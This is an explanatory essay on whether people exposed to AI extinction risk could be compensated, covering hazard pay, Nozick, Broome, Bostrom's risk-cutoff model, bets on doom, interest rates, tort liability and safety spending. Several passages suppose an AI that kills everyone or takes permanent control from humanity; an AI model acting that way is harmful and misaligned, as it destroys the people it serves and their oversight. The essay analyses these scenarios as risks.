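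Hazard pay differs from a share in the gains from AI because the worker receives it whether or not an accident happens. A miner who dies in November has already received ten months of the higher wage. Suppose someone whose remaining life is worth 100 points takes a job with a 10 per cent risk of death, and the extra pay adds 12 points of enjoyment before the worker faces the danger. An alternative contract provides extra pay only if the worker survives, and that pay adds 13.3 points.

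| | If the worker lives | If the worker dies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Paid before the danger | 112 | 12 | 102 |
| Paid only on survival | 113.3 | 0 | 102 |

The two contracts are equally good in expectation, so a worker who cared only about expected value would not object to being paid only on survival, much as Yaari's annuity buyers accept an income that stops at death. But with the advance payment, a worker who dies has received something, though it makes up for only 12 of the 100 points they lose.

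Since 12 points don't make up for a death, timing alone can't make hazard pay acceptable. Much of its justification comes from the worker's agreement. A miner who finds the wage too low can turn the job down, at least if there is other work, but someone who finds an AI developer's dividend too small can't refuse the risk. Even if the developer paid people in advance, as with hazard pay, they still wouldn't have agreed to the danger.

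### Nozick on paying for harm

The philosopher Robert Nozick asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether one person may violate another's rights without permission, provided they pay full compensation afterwards.

Nozick gives several reasons against allowing this in general. People would live in fear if they knew that others could assault them and then pay compensation, and those who were never attacked would receive nothing for their fear. Full compensation also gives victims only enough to make up for their loss, whereas someone free to refuse could have bargained for a share of the other party's gain. And no payment can compensate for some injuries, so a law that allowed them only if full compensation was paid would in practice forbid them.

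Risks are harder for him to deal with because they usually harm nobody. He considers banning a risky activity, allowing it with compensation for those it harms, and allowing it with compensation for everyone it puts at risk. He points out that people paid for their exposure could pool the money and use it to compensate whoever was harmed. Suppose a cricket club exposes each of 1,000 households to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £500 broken window. If it pays every household 50p, the pool contains £500 and can replace the window. Paying for the risk then has the same result as paying for the harm. If the harm is death, even a pool of £1 million can't bring the victim back, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay out the money or receive it.

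Nozick also discusses people who want to do something risky but lack the money or insurance to pay for any damage. He thinks others may forbid the activity but may then owe these people compensation for the disadvantage. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Driving is an ordinary part of life, and losing it is a serious hardship. He doesn't extend this compensation to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on other people without their consent.

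Neither an AI company nor any insurer could ever pay for an extinction, so the company is a clear case of someone who can't cover the damage they might cause. It is open to dispute whether stopping the company would impose a hardship like a driving ban, particularly if its work might save lives. Nozick doesn't offer a risk cutoff that would settle the matter. He thinks forbidding every action with any chance of violating someone's rights would be excessive, and that it is hard for a theory of natural rights to specify how small a chance is acceptable.

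### What failing the test leaves open

Broome limits his conclusion. If a project passes the compensation test and the winners actually pay the losers, nobody is worse off and the project is good. If it fails, somebody will be worse off, but the project can still be right on balance because of its benefits to others. The test can't determine whether a project that fails it is right, and every project that kills someone fails it.

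He explains the infinite price of death by imagining a compensation test that uses roses instead of money. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate a person for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Linnerooth objects that roses are just as nice in the rain, whereas money loses its value to someone who dies. People could also sell the roses and buy something more useful, which the dead can't do with money. These are good criticisms of the comparison, but her own model supports his point, because in it the wellbeing a person loses by dying is finite even though no payment could make up for it.

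The infinite figure also depends on asking what people would accept in return for dying. If they were asked instead what they would pay to stay alive, they could offer no more than everything they had or could borrow. Broome considers a related measure but doubts that it could be used in practice. Choosing between the two questions also involves a moral judgment. Asking what people would accept treats them as entitled to be free of the danger, while asking what they would pay treats them as having to buy safety.

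A defender of building AI therefore can't claim that a dividend paid on success compensates everyone exposed to the risk. They can still argue that the possible gains in wellbeing outweigh the possible losses, and Broome thinks such comparisons are unavoidable whenever a project is good for some people and bad for others. He also warns that adding up individuals' wellbeing may not capture everything bad about human extinction. In the running example, the defender would have to show that an expected value of 135 justifies risking the lives of people who would get nothing in return if they died.

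## Does it matter that everyone gains or loses together?

If AI kills everyone, the victims get nothing in return, but nobody else profits from the project that killed them. A different gamble could give each person the same odds but kill some people while the rest enjoy the gains. Bostrom's simplest model treats the two gambles alike, and a commenter on LessWrong used this to argue against it.

### Two deals

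In that model, the cutoff for the risk of extinction is 97 per cent. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The commenter took him at his word and compared two deals:

- **Deal 1:** There is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies now and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years.
- **Deal 2:** 97 per cent of people die now for certain, and the other 3 per cent live another 1,400 years. A lottery decides who survives.

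Both deals give each person a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life, which averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. The expected number of deaths is also the same, 7.76 billion out of eight billion. But under Deal 1 either everyone gets the long life or everyone dies, whereas under Deal 2 about 240 million people get it and everyone else dies.

The commenter expects most people to find Deal 2 abhorrent. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Deal 1 is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have children, while the survivors of Deal 2 could repopulate the earth. So Deal 1 must be abhorrent too. The comparison also works at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's model recommends launching when it is still 32 per cent. A lottery with those odds of death would kill about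 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to. The commenter admitted neglecting the inequality but didn't think it undermined the argument.

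This difference between the deals weakens the argument. Deal 1 is worse for future generations, but the argument works only if it is worse overall. If people find Deal 2 abhorrent because of something that Deal 1 lacks, their reaction is weak evidence about Deal 1.

Deliberate killing is one such feature, but it's easy to remove. Suppose an AI designs a longevity drug that everybody takes before anyone discovers that it kills 97 per cent of users. Nobody chose the victims, but many people would still think it unfair that the survivors owe their extra centuries to a project that killed everyone else. Nobody in Deal 1 benefits from a project that killed others, because people receive the gain only if the AI has killed no one.

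Fairness can count in favour of a gamble in which the gains and the deaths occur in different possible worlds. If both occurred in the same world, the people who die would be no better off, and there would also be inequality between them and the survivors.

Economists can measure that inequality by finding the equal level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the unequal outcome. One method takes the average of the square roots of people's wellbeing and squares the result. In a lottery version of the running example, 10 per cent of people die and the rest have lives worth 150, which by this method is as good as everyone having 121.5. The common-fate version keeps its expected value of 135, because everyone has the same wellbeing in either outcome. If the risk is 20 per cent instead, the lottery is worth 96 and the common-fate gamble 120. The baseline is 100, so someone who judged outcomes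 this way would reject the lottery and accept the common-fate gamble.

Bostrom gives extra weight to the worst off in part of his paper. If this weighting applies to outcomes, it doesn't favour either deal, because both have the same expected number of people at each level of wellbeing. A preference for Deal 1 has to come from caring about how people fare compared with one another.

### Equality and catastrophe

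Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that wanting to share risks equally conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes. Suppose Ann's risk of death is *a*, Ben's is *b*, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both die is *a* × *b*, which is greatest, for a fixed sum of risks, when the risks are equal. For example, if the risks total 100 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that both die when Ann and Ben bear 50 per cent each, but no chance that both die when Ann bears the whole risk.

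Let u(n) be how good it is for n people to die. The expected value of the arrangement is then:

constant + a × b × [u(0) + u(2) − 2 × u(1)]

A planner who wants to equalise the risks must prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. A planner who is averse to catastrophes prefers the one certain death. So a planner who cares only about the number of deaths cannot consistently be averse to catastrophes and also want to equalise the risks.

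Keeney's result covers independent risks. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends it to correlated risks, noting that the assumption of independence limits its relevance to real catastrophes. Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey (2012) also consider correlated risks when they compare ways of judging life-or-death prospects. When risks are correlated, the formula uses the actual probability of both deaths instead of a × b. The table shows four arrangements, each with an average of one death.

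| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% | No | Never |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes | Never |
| Each has a separate coin toss | 25% | 50% | 25% | Yes | Half the time |
| One coin toss decides for both | 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes | Always |

Deal 2 is like the table's second row and Deal 1 is like its fourth. Sharing a single coin toss gives the most equal results but also the greatest chance of losing both people. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths, which correspond roughly to the table's last two columns. Other ideas of fairness also conflict. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, works out which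 of six principles for distributing risk between two people are compatible.

A planner who considers only the number of deaths can't distinguish between the first two rows, though most people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to condemn Ann outright. Keeney's proof is sound, but counting only deaths leaves out much of what people mean by fairness.

There is some evidence about which consideration matters more to people. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1 in N risk of death for everyone. A majority showed aversion to catastrophe in the choices tested. But when N is large, the independent risks carry about a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths and almost no chance of more than five. People's attitudes to losing a few lives instead of one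 are weak evidence of how they would regard extinction, which would also destroy things that smaller disasters leave intact.

### What a shared death takes away

In Deal 2, 240 million people would survive, about as many as were alive in Roman times. The children or friends of the dead may inherit their property and finish their work, and even strangers could carry on their language and traditions. If everyone dies in Deal 1, nobody is left to do any of this.

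Nobody would be left to grieve either, whereas the survivors of Deal 2 would have lost nearly everyone they knew. The commenter suggested that the lottery could select whole groups of family and friends, so fewer survivors would be bereaved. If the groups grew from families to towns and then to countries, Deal 2 would gradually turn into Deal 1. Larger groups would separate fewer people from those they love, but would also make it more likely that nobody survived.

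The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people rely on humanity's survival more than they realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet he expects that much of what they do would seem less worthwhile. A scientist might see little point in starting cancer research that would take a century to finish. Scheffler also considers a world where everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early in that world, so grief over early deaths can't explain the loss of purpose.

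A critic in the discussion of Bostrom's paper raised a similar case, saying that almost any elected politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive stayed happy until death. Another commenter doubted that people care so much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues. The survey found that people don't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it "in the most straightforward and unqualified way". The survey is evidence against assuming that everyone shares Scheffler's view, though people's first answers may not reflect what they would think after imagining his cases. Birth rates are weaker evidence, because someone who chooses not to have children can still be horrified at the thought of nobody else having any.

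If Scheffler is right, extinction is worse for people than ordinary death, because after an ordinary death others can continue the person's projects. The running example gives both a value of 0. If the loss of those projects lowers the value of the catastrophe world to −20, the risk cutoff falls from 33.3 to 29.4 per cent. Even someone who counts only the interests of existing people should include this loss, because it is a loss to them. The loss needn't be enormous, though, since a good meal would presumably still be worth eating if humanity were about to end, and people who lived another 1,400 years could finish many of their projects themselves.

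If the lives of future generations count as well, they can easily dominate the calculation. Let F be the value of all future generations, measured so that the remaining lives of everyone alive today are worth 1 in total without the AI. In the running example, success raises the value of those lives to 1.5. If it leaves future generations as well off as they would otherwise have been, building is worthwhile when:

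(1 − p) × (1.5 + F) > 1 + F

The cutoff is therefore 0.5/(1.5 + F). In a lottery version, where a fraction p of people die and the survivors rebuild, F appears in full on both sides and cancels.

| Value of future generations (F) | Cutoff if everyone dies or nobody does | Cutoff if a fraction p die and the rest rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 33.3% |
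| 100 | 0.5% | 33.3% |

F reaches 10 with little more than 600 years of births at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year, even if a whole new life counts for no more than the remaining life of someone alive today. At that value, a planner could accept losing a third of humanity in the lottery version but only a 4.3 per cent chance of losing everyone. The one-third figure is too high because it ignores the lottery's unfairness, but the comparison shows how much the acceptable risk depends on whether anyone survives.

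If successful AI also made the lives of future generations 10 per cent better, the cutoff would level off at about 9 per cent as F grew, instead of falling to zero. But people who waited for a safer version could still secure most of that improvement, because most of the people it would benefit would live far in the future.

### Could AI successors preserve the value?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett disputes the assumption that extinction would eliminate F. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation, whose members could be conscious and have lives as good as human ones. Barnett argues that a utilitarian who cares about wellbeing wherever it occurs has no reason to prefer a human future to an equally happy AI future, and that those who prefer it anyway are favouring their own species. He compares AIs replacing humans to one human generation replacing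 the next.

Barnett accepts that the death of everyone now alive would be a disaster. But if AI successors would preserve the value of the future, the choice depends mainly on what is good for existing people. He thinks that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent have a good practical reason to speed up AI development, since it could give them longer and healthier lives.

His argument succeeds only if the successors' lives are worth nearly as much as the human lives they replace. If AI successors preserve a fraction s of F, the cutoff becomes 0.5/(1.5 + (1 − s) × F). With F at 10, preserving half the value raises the cutoff from 4.3 to only 7.7 per cent, and preserving 90 per cent raises it to 20 per cent. With F at 100, preserving half still leaves the cutoff below 1 per cent.

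A critic objected that Barnett had given no evidence that the two civilisations would be comparable, and that AIs might have no moral value at all. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could turn out to be far better or far worse than a human one, so he recommended suspending judgement. But anyone deciding whether to build the AI needs some estimate of s, and suspending judgement doesn't justify setting it to 1. Humans are known to be conscious and to care about one another's wellbeing. An AI that killed everyone might not be conscious, and it would already have shown little regard for beings known to be conscious. Barnett is right that preferring humans merely because they are human needs a defence, but these doubts about AI successors don't depend on that preference.

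AI successors also couldn't restore what existing people lose. Some scientists might take comfort in the thought that an AI would continue their research, but few parents would accept the AI that killed their children as a successor.

### The same fate but different stakes

People who face the same outcome may have different amounts to lose. Suppose an old person can expect 5 more years of life and a child can expect 70. If success would give them both another 1,400 years, the old person's cutoff is 1 − 5/1,400, or 99.6 per cent, and the child's is 1 − 70/1,400, or 95 per cent. At the 97 per cent risk in Deal 1, each would have an average of 42 years left, which is a gain of 37 years for the old person and a loss of 28 for the child.

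| What success gives them both | Cutoff with 5 years left | Cutoff with 70 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 99.6% | 95.0% |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 87% | 31% |
| 100 years | 95% | 30% |

Both cutoffs in the first row are near 100 per cent, which makes the two people seem closer than they are. The child needs a 5 per cent chance of success to break even, 14 times what the old person needs. If they discount the future, or if success gives them only 100 years, any risk between about a third and 85 per cent is a good bet for the old person but not for the child. An average cutoff for the whole population hides this disagreement, even though everyone faces the same probability of dying on the same day.

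The difference in stakes also makes a common-fate catastrophe less equal than the coin-toss table suggests. In comparing people of different ages, Bostrom rejects the idea that someone is better off simply for having already lived longer, and finds it more plausible to compare how long people live in total. In one of his examples, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose, which would keep either of them alive until 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, because both would otherwise live for 30 years.

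By the same measure, extinction has very unequal results. If everyone died today, an 80-year-old would have had 80 years of life and a 10-year-old would have had 10. Bostrom rejects the view that 70 years is a full life, but if it were true, the inequality would be even greater, because the 80-year-old would lose almost nothing and the 10-year-old would lose 60 valuable years.

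## Can the gains be paid in, or before, the worlds where catastrophe happens?

If everyone dies, neither the old nor the young receive a dividend that depends on success. A developer could try to avoid this problem by paying people before the danger arrives, or by setting aside something that would still reach them afterwards. Such arrangements can work between two people, but most fail when everyone needs the payment at once.

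### Gains people already have

People have been using AI for several years to write software, translate documents and look up medical advice. Someone who later died in an AI catastrophe would still have had those benefits.

The promised gains are far larger, such as the growth of 10 per cent a year that Jones considers. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. At the odds in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they should expect a profit if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent.

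The gains so far are hard to measure because AI's contribution is mixed up with other causes of economic growth. Suppose AI has already raised everyone's consumption permanently by 2 per cent, as much as a year of ordinary growth. With Jones's value of life and γ at 2, that gain is worth about 0.3 points on the running example's scale. Doubling consumption, which would take about seven years at 10 per cent growth, is worth 8.3 points, and a tenfold rise is worth 15.

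Even if these early gains were much larger, they could not offset the risk of the next system, because they are part of the baseline: people keep today's AI whether or not anyone builds that system. If safe AI kept improving until ordinary life was worth 110, while the success world was still worth 150, the risk cutoff would fall from 33.3 to 26.7 per cent, because people would have more to lose.

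A dangerous project might also produce gains for some years before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose it doubles the income of someone with 40 years left to live, then kills everyone after ten years. That person loses 30 years, worth 75 points. The higher income during the first ten years makes up for only 2 of those points, and unlimited wealth over the same period would make up for 4.

### Paying the pessimist first

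In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way to bet on the end of the world, although nobody would be around to collect. Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives the terms:

- Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start.
- Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.
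- The world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.
- Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had $100 to use that he never has to repay. He gets the money even if the catastrophe happens because, like the miner who receives hazard pay, he is paid before anyone knows whether it will.

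Caplan sees the deal mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent, the yearly return that would double his money by 2030. At a rate of 2 per cent, someone in Yudkowsky's position who cared only about expected money would accept if they put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35 per cent. But Yudkowsky wrote that he strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning public bets.

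*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes Caplan's similar deal with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. With less than four years to run, the deal breaks even at about a 46 per cent chance of doom. Colbourn has also made a €10,000 bet. According to the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, the stake was that large because a small one would attract less attention.

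Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks pessimists should. That would be good advice for someone nearly certain of doom, but a person who puts the risk at 10 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of having to repay the debt, so the danger makes borrowing only slightly more attractive. Paying the pessimist in advance has a similar problem. If the pessimist spends the money, the optimist may never get it back, and if the pessimist keeps enough in reserve to repay it, they gain little from the advance.

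### Why everyone cannot be paid in advance

The bet moved $100 of spending power from Caplan to Yudkowsky in 2017 without creating any goods. If everyone on Earth wanted an advance on the profits of AI, nobody would be left to provide one, because the goods those profits might buy do not exist yet.

Unlike a single country, the world as a whole cannot borrow from abroad, but it could consume more now by investing less. If people invest a fifth of what they produce, stopping all investment would raise consumption by a quarter, at least until machines and buildings wore out. But then nobody would be building the data centres that the windfall depends on.

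AI companies could still pay the public out of their shareholders' money. Shareholders who sold their stakes to raise the cash would need buyers willing to consume less, so this too redistributes spending. And the payments would soon become impossibly large. The average American in the earlier sections has 40 years left to live. Suppose the danger comes in ten years, and a company pays this person every year until then and nothing afterwards.

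| Risk of death after ten years | Yearly payment needed in advance |
|---|---|
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 5% | $360,000 |
| More than 5.6% | No amount is enough |

American output is about $85,000 a person. A payment for the 1 per cent risk would therefore take a tenth of the country's output, and a payment for the 5 per cent risk would take more than four times that output. If the risk is above 5.6 per cent, even ten years of unlimited wealth would be worth less to this person than what they stand to lose.

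### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates would rise if people expected either great wealth or extinction, since in both cases they would have little reason to save. If people tried to spend the windfall early, many would want to borrow and few would want to lend, so rates would rise until people stopped trying to spend more than was available.

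The simplest version of their model is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures people's willingness to shift spending between years. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Extinction risk counts as extra impatience, so a 5 per cent yearly risk would add about 5 percentage points to the interest rate.

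There is reasonable evidence for both halves of the argument. Chow and colleagues found that, across many countries, real interest rates tended to be about half a percentage point higher when forecasters expected one more percentage point of long-run growth. They also cite studies of how people plan when their life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment gave them longer to live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

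In an earlier version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

The link between AI and interest rates has since become less clear. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI gives people new things to buy, for example, extra money may stay useful even to the rich, who would then still want to save. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published models with opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. Competition to get rich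 beforehand could then push one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent. In a later Maresca paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term American government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around the time of 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, although they can't rule out other causes.

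Their model also implies that we could not use bond prices to tell whether people expected to receive the gains from AI ("bliss") or to die before those gains arrived ("doom"). An extra dollar is worth nothing to someone who is dead and almost nothing to someone who is already extremely rich, so lenders would demand high interest rates in either case.

### Insurance and lawsuits

Insurance can move money from outcomes where a person's home survives to outcomes where it burns down, because householders whose homes don't burn down pay for those whose homes do. In a catastrophe that harms everyone, there are no unharmed policyholders to pay the claims.

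A lawsuit fails for similar reasons, since it needs a living claimant, a working court and a defendant with money. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. The threat of a lawsuit after such a disaster does little to make a company careful beforehand.

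Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI causes harm that its developer can pay for, but the accident was a near miss for something much worse. The added damages would charge the developer for having risked the larger disaster.

Suppose an AI has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident its developer could pay for and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The disaster's expected cost is one ten-thousandth of that, or $1 billion. If a court would add $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company's expected payment rises by 1 per cent of that, also $1 billion, which gives it a reason to take the disaster into account.

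American law would have to change for this to work. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, claimants must currently prove that the developer was negligent, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil would make developers liable without proof of negligence. He would also require them to buy liability insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models might be, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk by him (2026).

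Weil accepts several limits to the scheme. It works poorly if near misses are rare, or if developers expect them to be. The prospect of huge damages might also lead companies to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely, so Weil argues that damages should depend heavily on how much the precautions against a particular accident would also reduce the larger risk. Finally, a company that pushes ahead may cause its rivals to hurry, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that courts could not sensibly make it pay for the harm those rivals cause.

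The court would also need to know that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, so the two sides in a trial could find witnesses whose figures differed a thousandfold. By the same method, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which would kill eight billion people, would add $800 trillion to the bill for the smaller accident. That is several times the world's yearly output. The company would go bankrupt after paying a tiny part of it, so its owners would lose no more money if they made the danger ten times worse.

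Some lawyers would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability deals directly with the main problem, that AI developers impose risks on other people.

Even if Weil's scheme worked well, the damages would go to people who survived a smaller accident. People who died in a later catastrophe would gain only if the threat of damages had made that catastrophe less likely.

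### What investors stand to lose

An investor in an AI company collects only if catastrophe is avoided. Chow and colleagues point out that if the company's AI kills everyone, its shares become worthless along with every other asset. An investor who fears extinction therefore gains no protection by selling AI shares and buying farmland or government bonds. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the price of a risky asset relative to a safe one depends only on what happens if doom has not arrived.

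Investors can avoid losses from an ordinary industrial danger by investing elsewhere. If they think a chemical plant may explode, they pay less for its owner's shares and buy another company's instead, which gives the owner a reason to make the plant safer. The risk of extinction also lowers the price of AI shares somewhat, because extinction would replace outcomes in which the company made a fortune, but no investor can escape that loss by buying other shares.

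Investors and founders would die in the catastrophe too, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. But fear of dying makes them only as careful as the value they place on their own lives warrants. In the running example, suppose a founder can take a shortcut that raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 11 per cent. If catastrophe is avoided, the shortcut will make the founder's life worth 153 instead of 150 and leave nobody else better off.

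| | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 135 | 136.2 |
| Everyone else | 135 | 133.5 |

A founder who cared only about their own prospects would take the shortcut. It would add 80 million expected deaths, but such a founder would count only their own extra 1 per cent chance of dying. Many founders presumably care about other people, but their profits give them no further reason to.

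Jones calls such effects on other people "huge externalities" and thinks that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave everybody better off. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that companies use to train AI and spend the money on safety research.

### If people survive but lose control

Humanity could permanently lose control over the future without anyone dying. People would then still be alive to use a payment, though it is less clear who could make it.

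Losing control of AI is different from losing a job to it, because a government that can still tax the AI's owners could compensate people for lost income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by half but also halves ordinary households' share of it. If those households begin with nearly all of the world's consumption, set at 100, they end up with 75 out of a total of 150. The government could then take 50 from the AI's owners, waste half of it, and still bring the households back to 100. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen admits that it contains mistakes, including a proposition that is wrong as written, but this result needs only simple arithmetic.

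A promise to share the gains from AI is useful only if somebody can keep it, and there may be nobody who can if the AI has taken control. The company that promised a dividend may no longer own anything, and a court may be unable to enforce the promise. A company that had signed a Windfall Clause, a pledge to give away profits above some threshold, could honour it only while it still controlled the profits. Shares and savings accounts also depend on somebody keeping a promise. The AI might decide to look after people well, but they would then depend on its goodwill rather than on any promise.

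Suppose a disempowered life is worth 50 on the running example's scale. Full compensation would take another 50 points, and if there were a one in ten chance that the new rulers honoured the promise, the promise would have an expected value of 5. Even if they kept it, the compensation might not be enough, since people who have permanently lost any say over their future can't buy that say back with a larger income.

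Research on AI and financial markets does little to answer this question. Chow and colleagues define unaligned AI as AI that causes extinction, so their model leaves out survivors of a catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi assume that after doom or bliss it no longer matters what assets anyone owns. This assumption is meant to keep the model simple, but it fairly describes what might happen to the savings of people who had lost control.

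Caplan, the optimist, would win his bet with Yudkowsky even if AI disempowered humanity. Yudkowsky, who warned of the danger, owes him $200 if humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, even if an AI has taken over everything else.

### Spending on safety instead

Money spent on safety also has to come out of somebody's present income. But the same research can protect everyone, whereas each advance payment benefits only the person who receives it. If $100 of research makes AI slightly safer, all eight billion people are slightly safer.

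Lowering the risk of catastrophe also helps people whom a dividend cannot reach. In the running example, lowering it from 10 to 9 per cent raises everyone's expected value by 1.5 points. To do as much good, a developer would have to add about 1.7 points to the value of the success world, and only people who had survived anyway would benefit.

Slowing technology down does not always lower the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if a dangerous technology already exists, halting progress is dangerous too. Further progress may produce ways to control the technology, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety.

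To estimate how much a society should spend on reducing extinction risk, Jones starts with Covid-19. He says Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. At his usual value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Spread over 20 years, that is at least 5 per cent of GDP a year.

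That would be a reasonable price for removing the whole risk, but safety spending might remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model with these baseline assumptions:

- There is a single 1 per cent risk of extinction, which comes after ten years.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, and γ is 2.
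- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of its GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. He also ran ten million simulations with other values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The average result was 8.1 per cent of GDP. About two thirds of the simulations justified spending at least 1 per cent, and a third justified spending nothing.

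These figures look too high. Over ten years, 15.8 per cent of GDP is about $134,000 a person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure spending as a share of ten years' output but value a life at 180 of those ten-year blocks instead of 180 years, which makes the value of a life ten times too high.

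The table below gives Jones's results and the results of the same model with a life worth 180 years of consumption.

| Initial risk of extinction | Yearly spending in Jones's paper | Yearly spending with the units corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | Not given | 15.8% |

With the correction, Jones's baseline no longer justifies any spending. But a 5 per cent risk, the median estimate in the large survey of AI researchers, justifies spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. In the model, even a 1 per cent risk would justify about 2.7 per cent if people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, assuming, as Jones does, that a newborn's life is worth twice a 40-year-old's remaining life.

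Jones says the right amount to spend "is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026). Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future. Both claims could be true even though Jones's percentages are too high.

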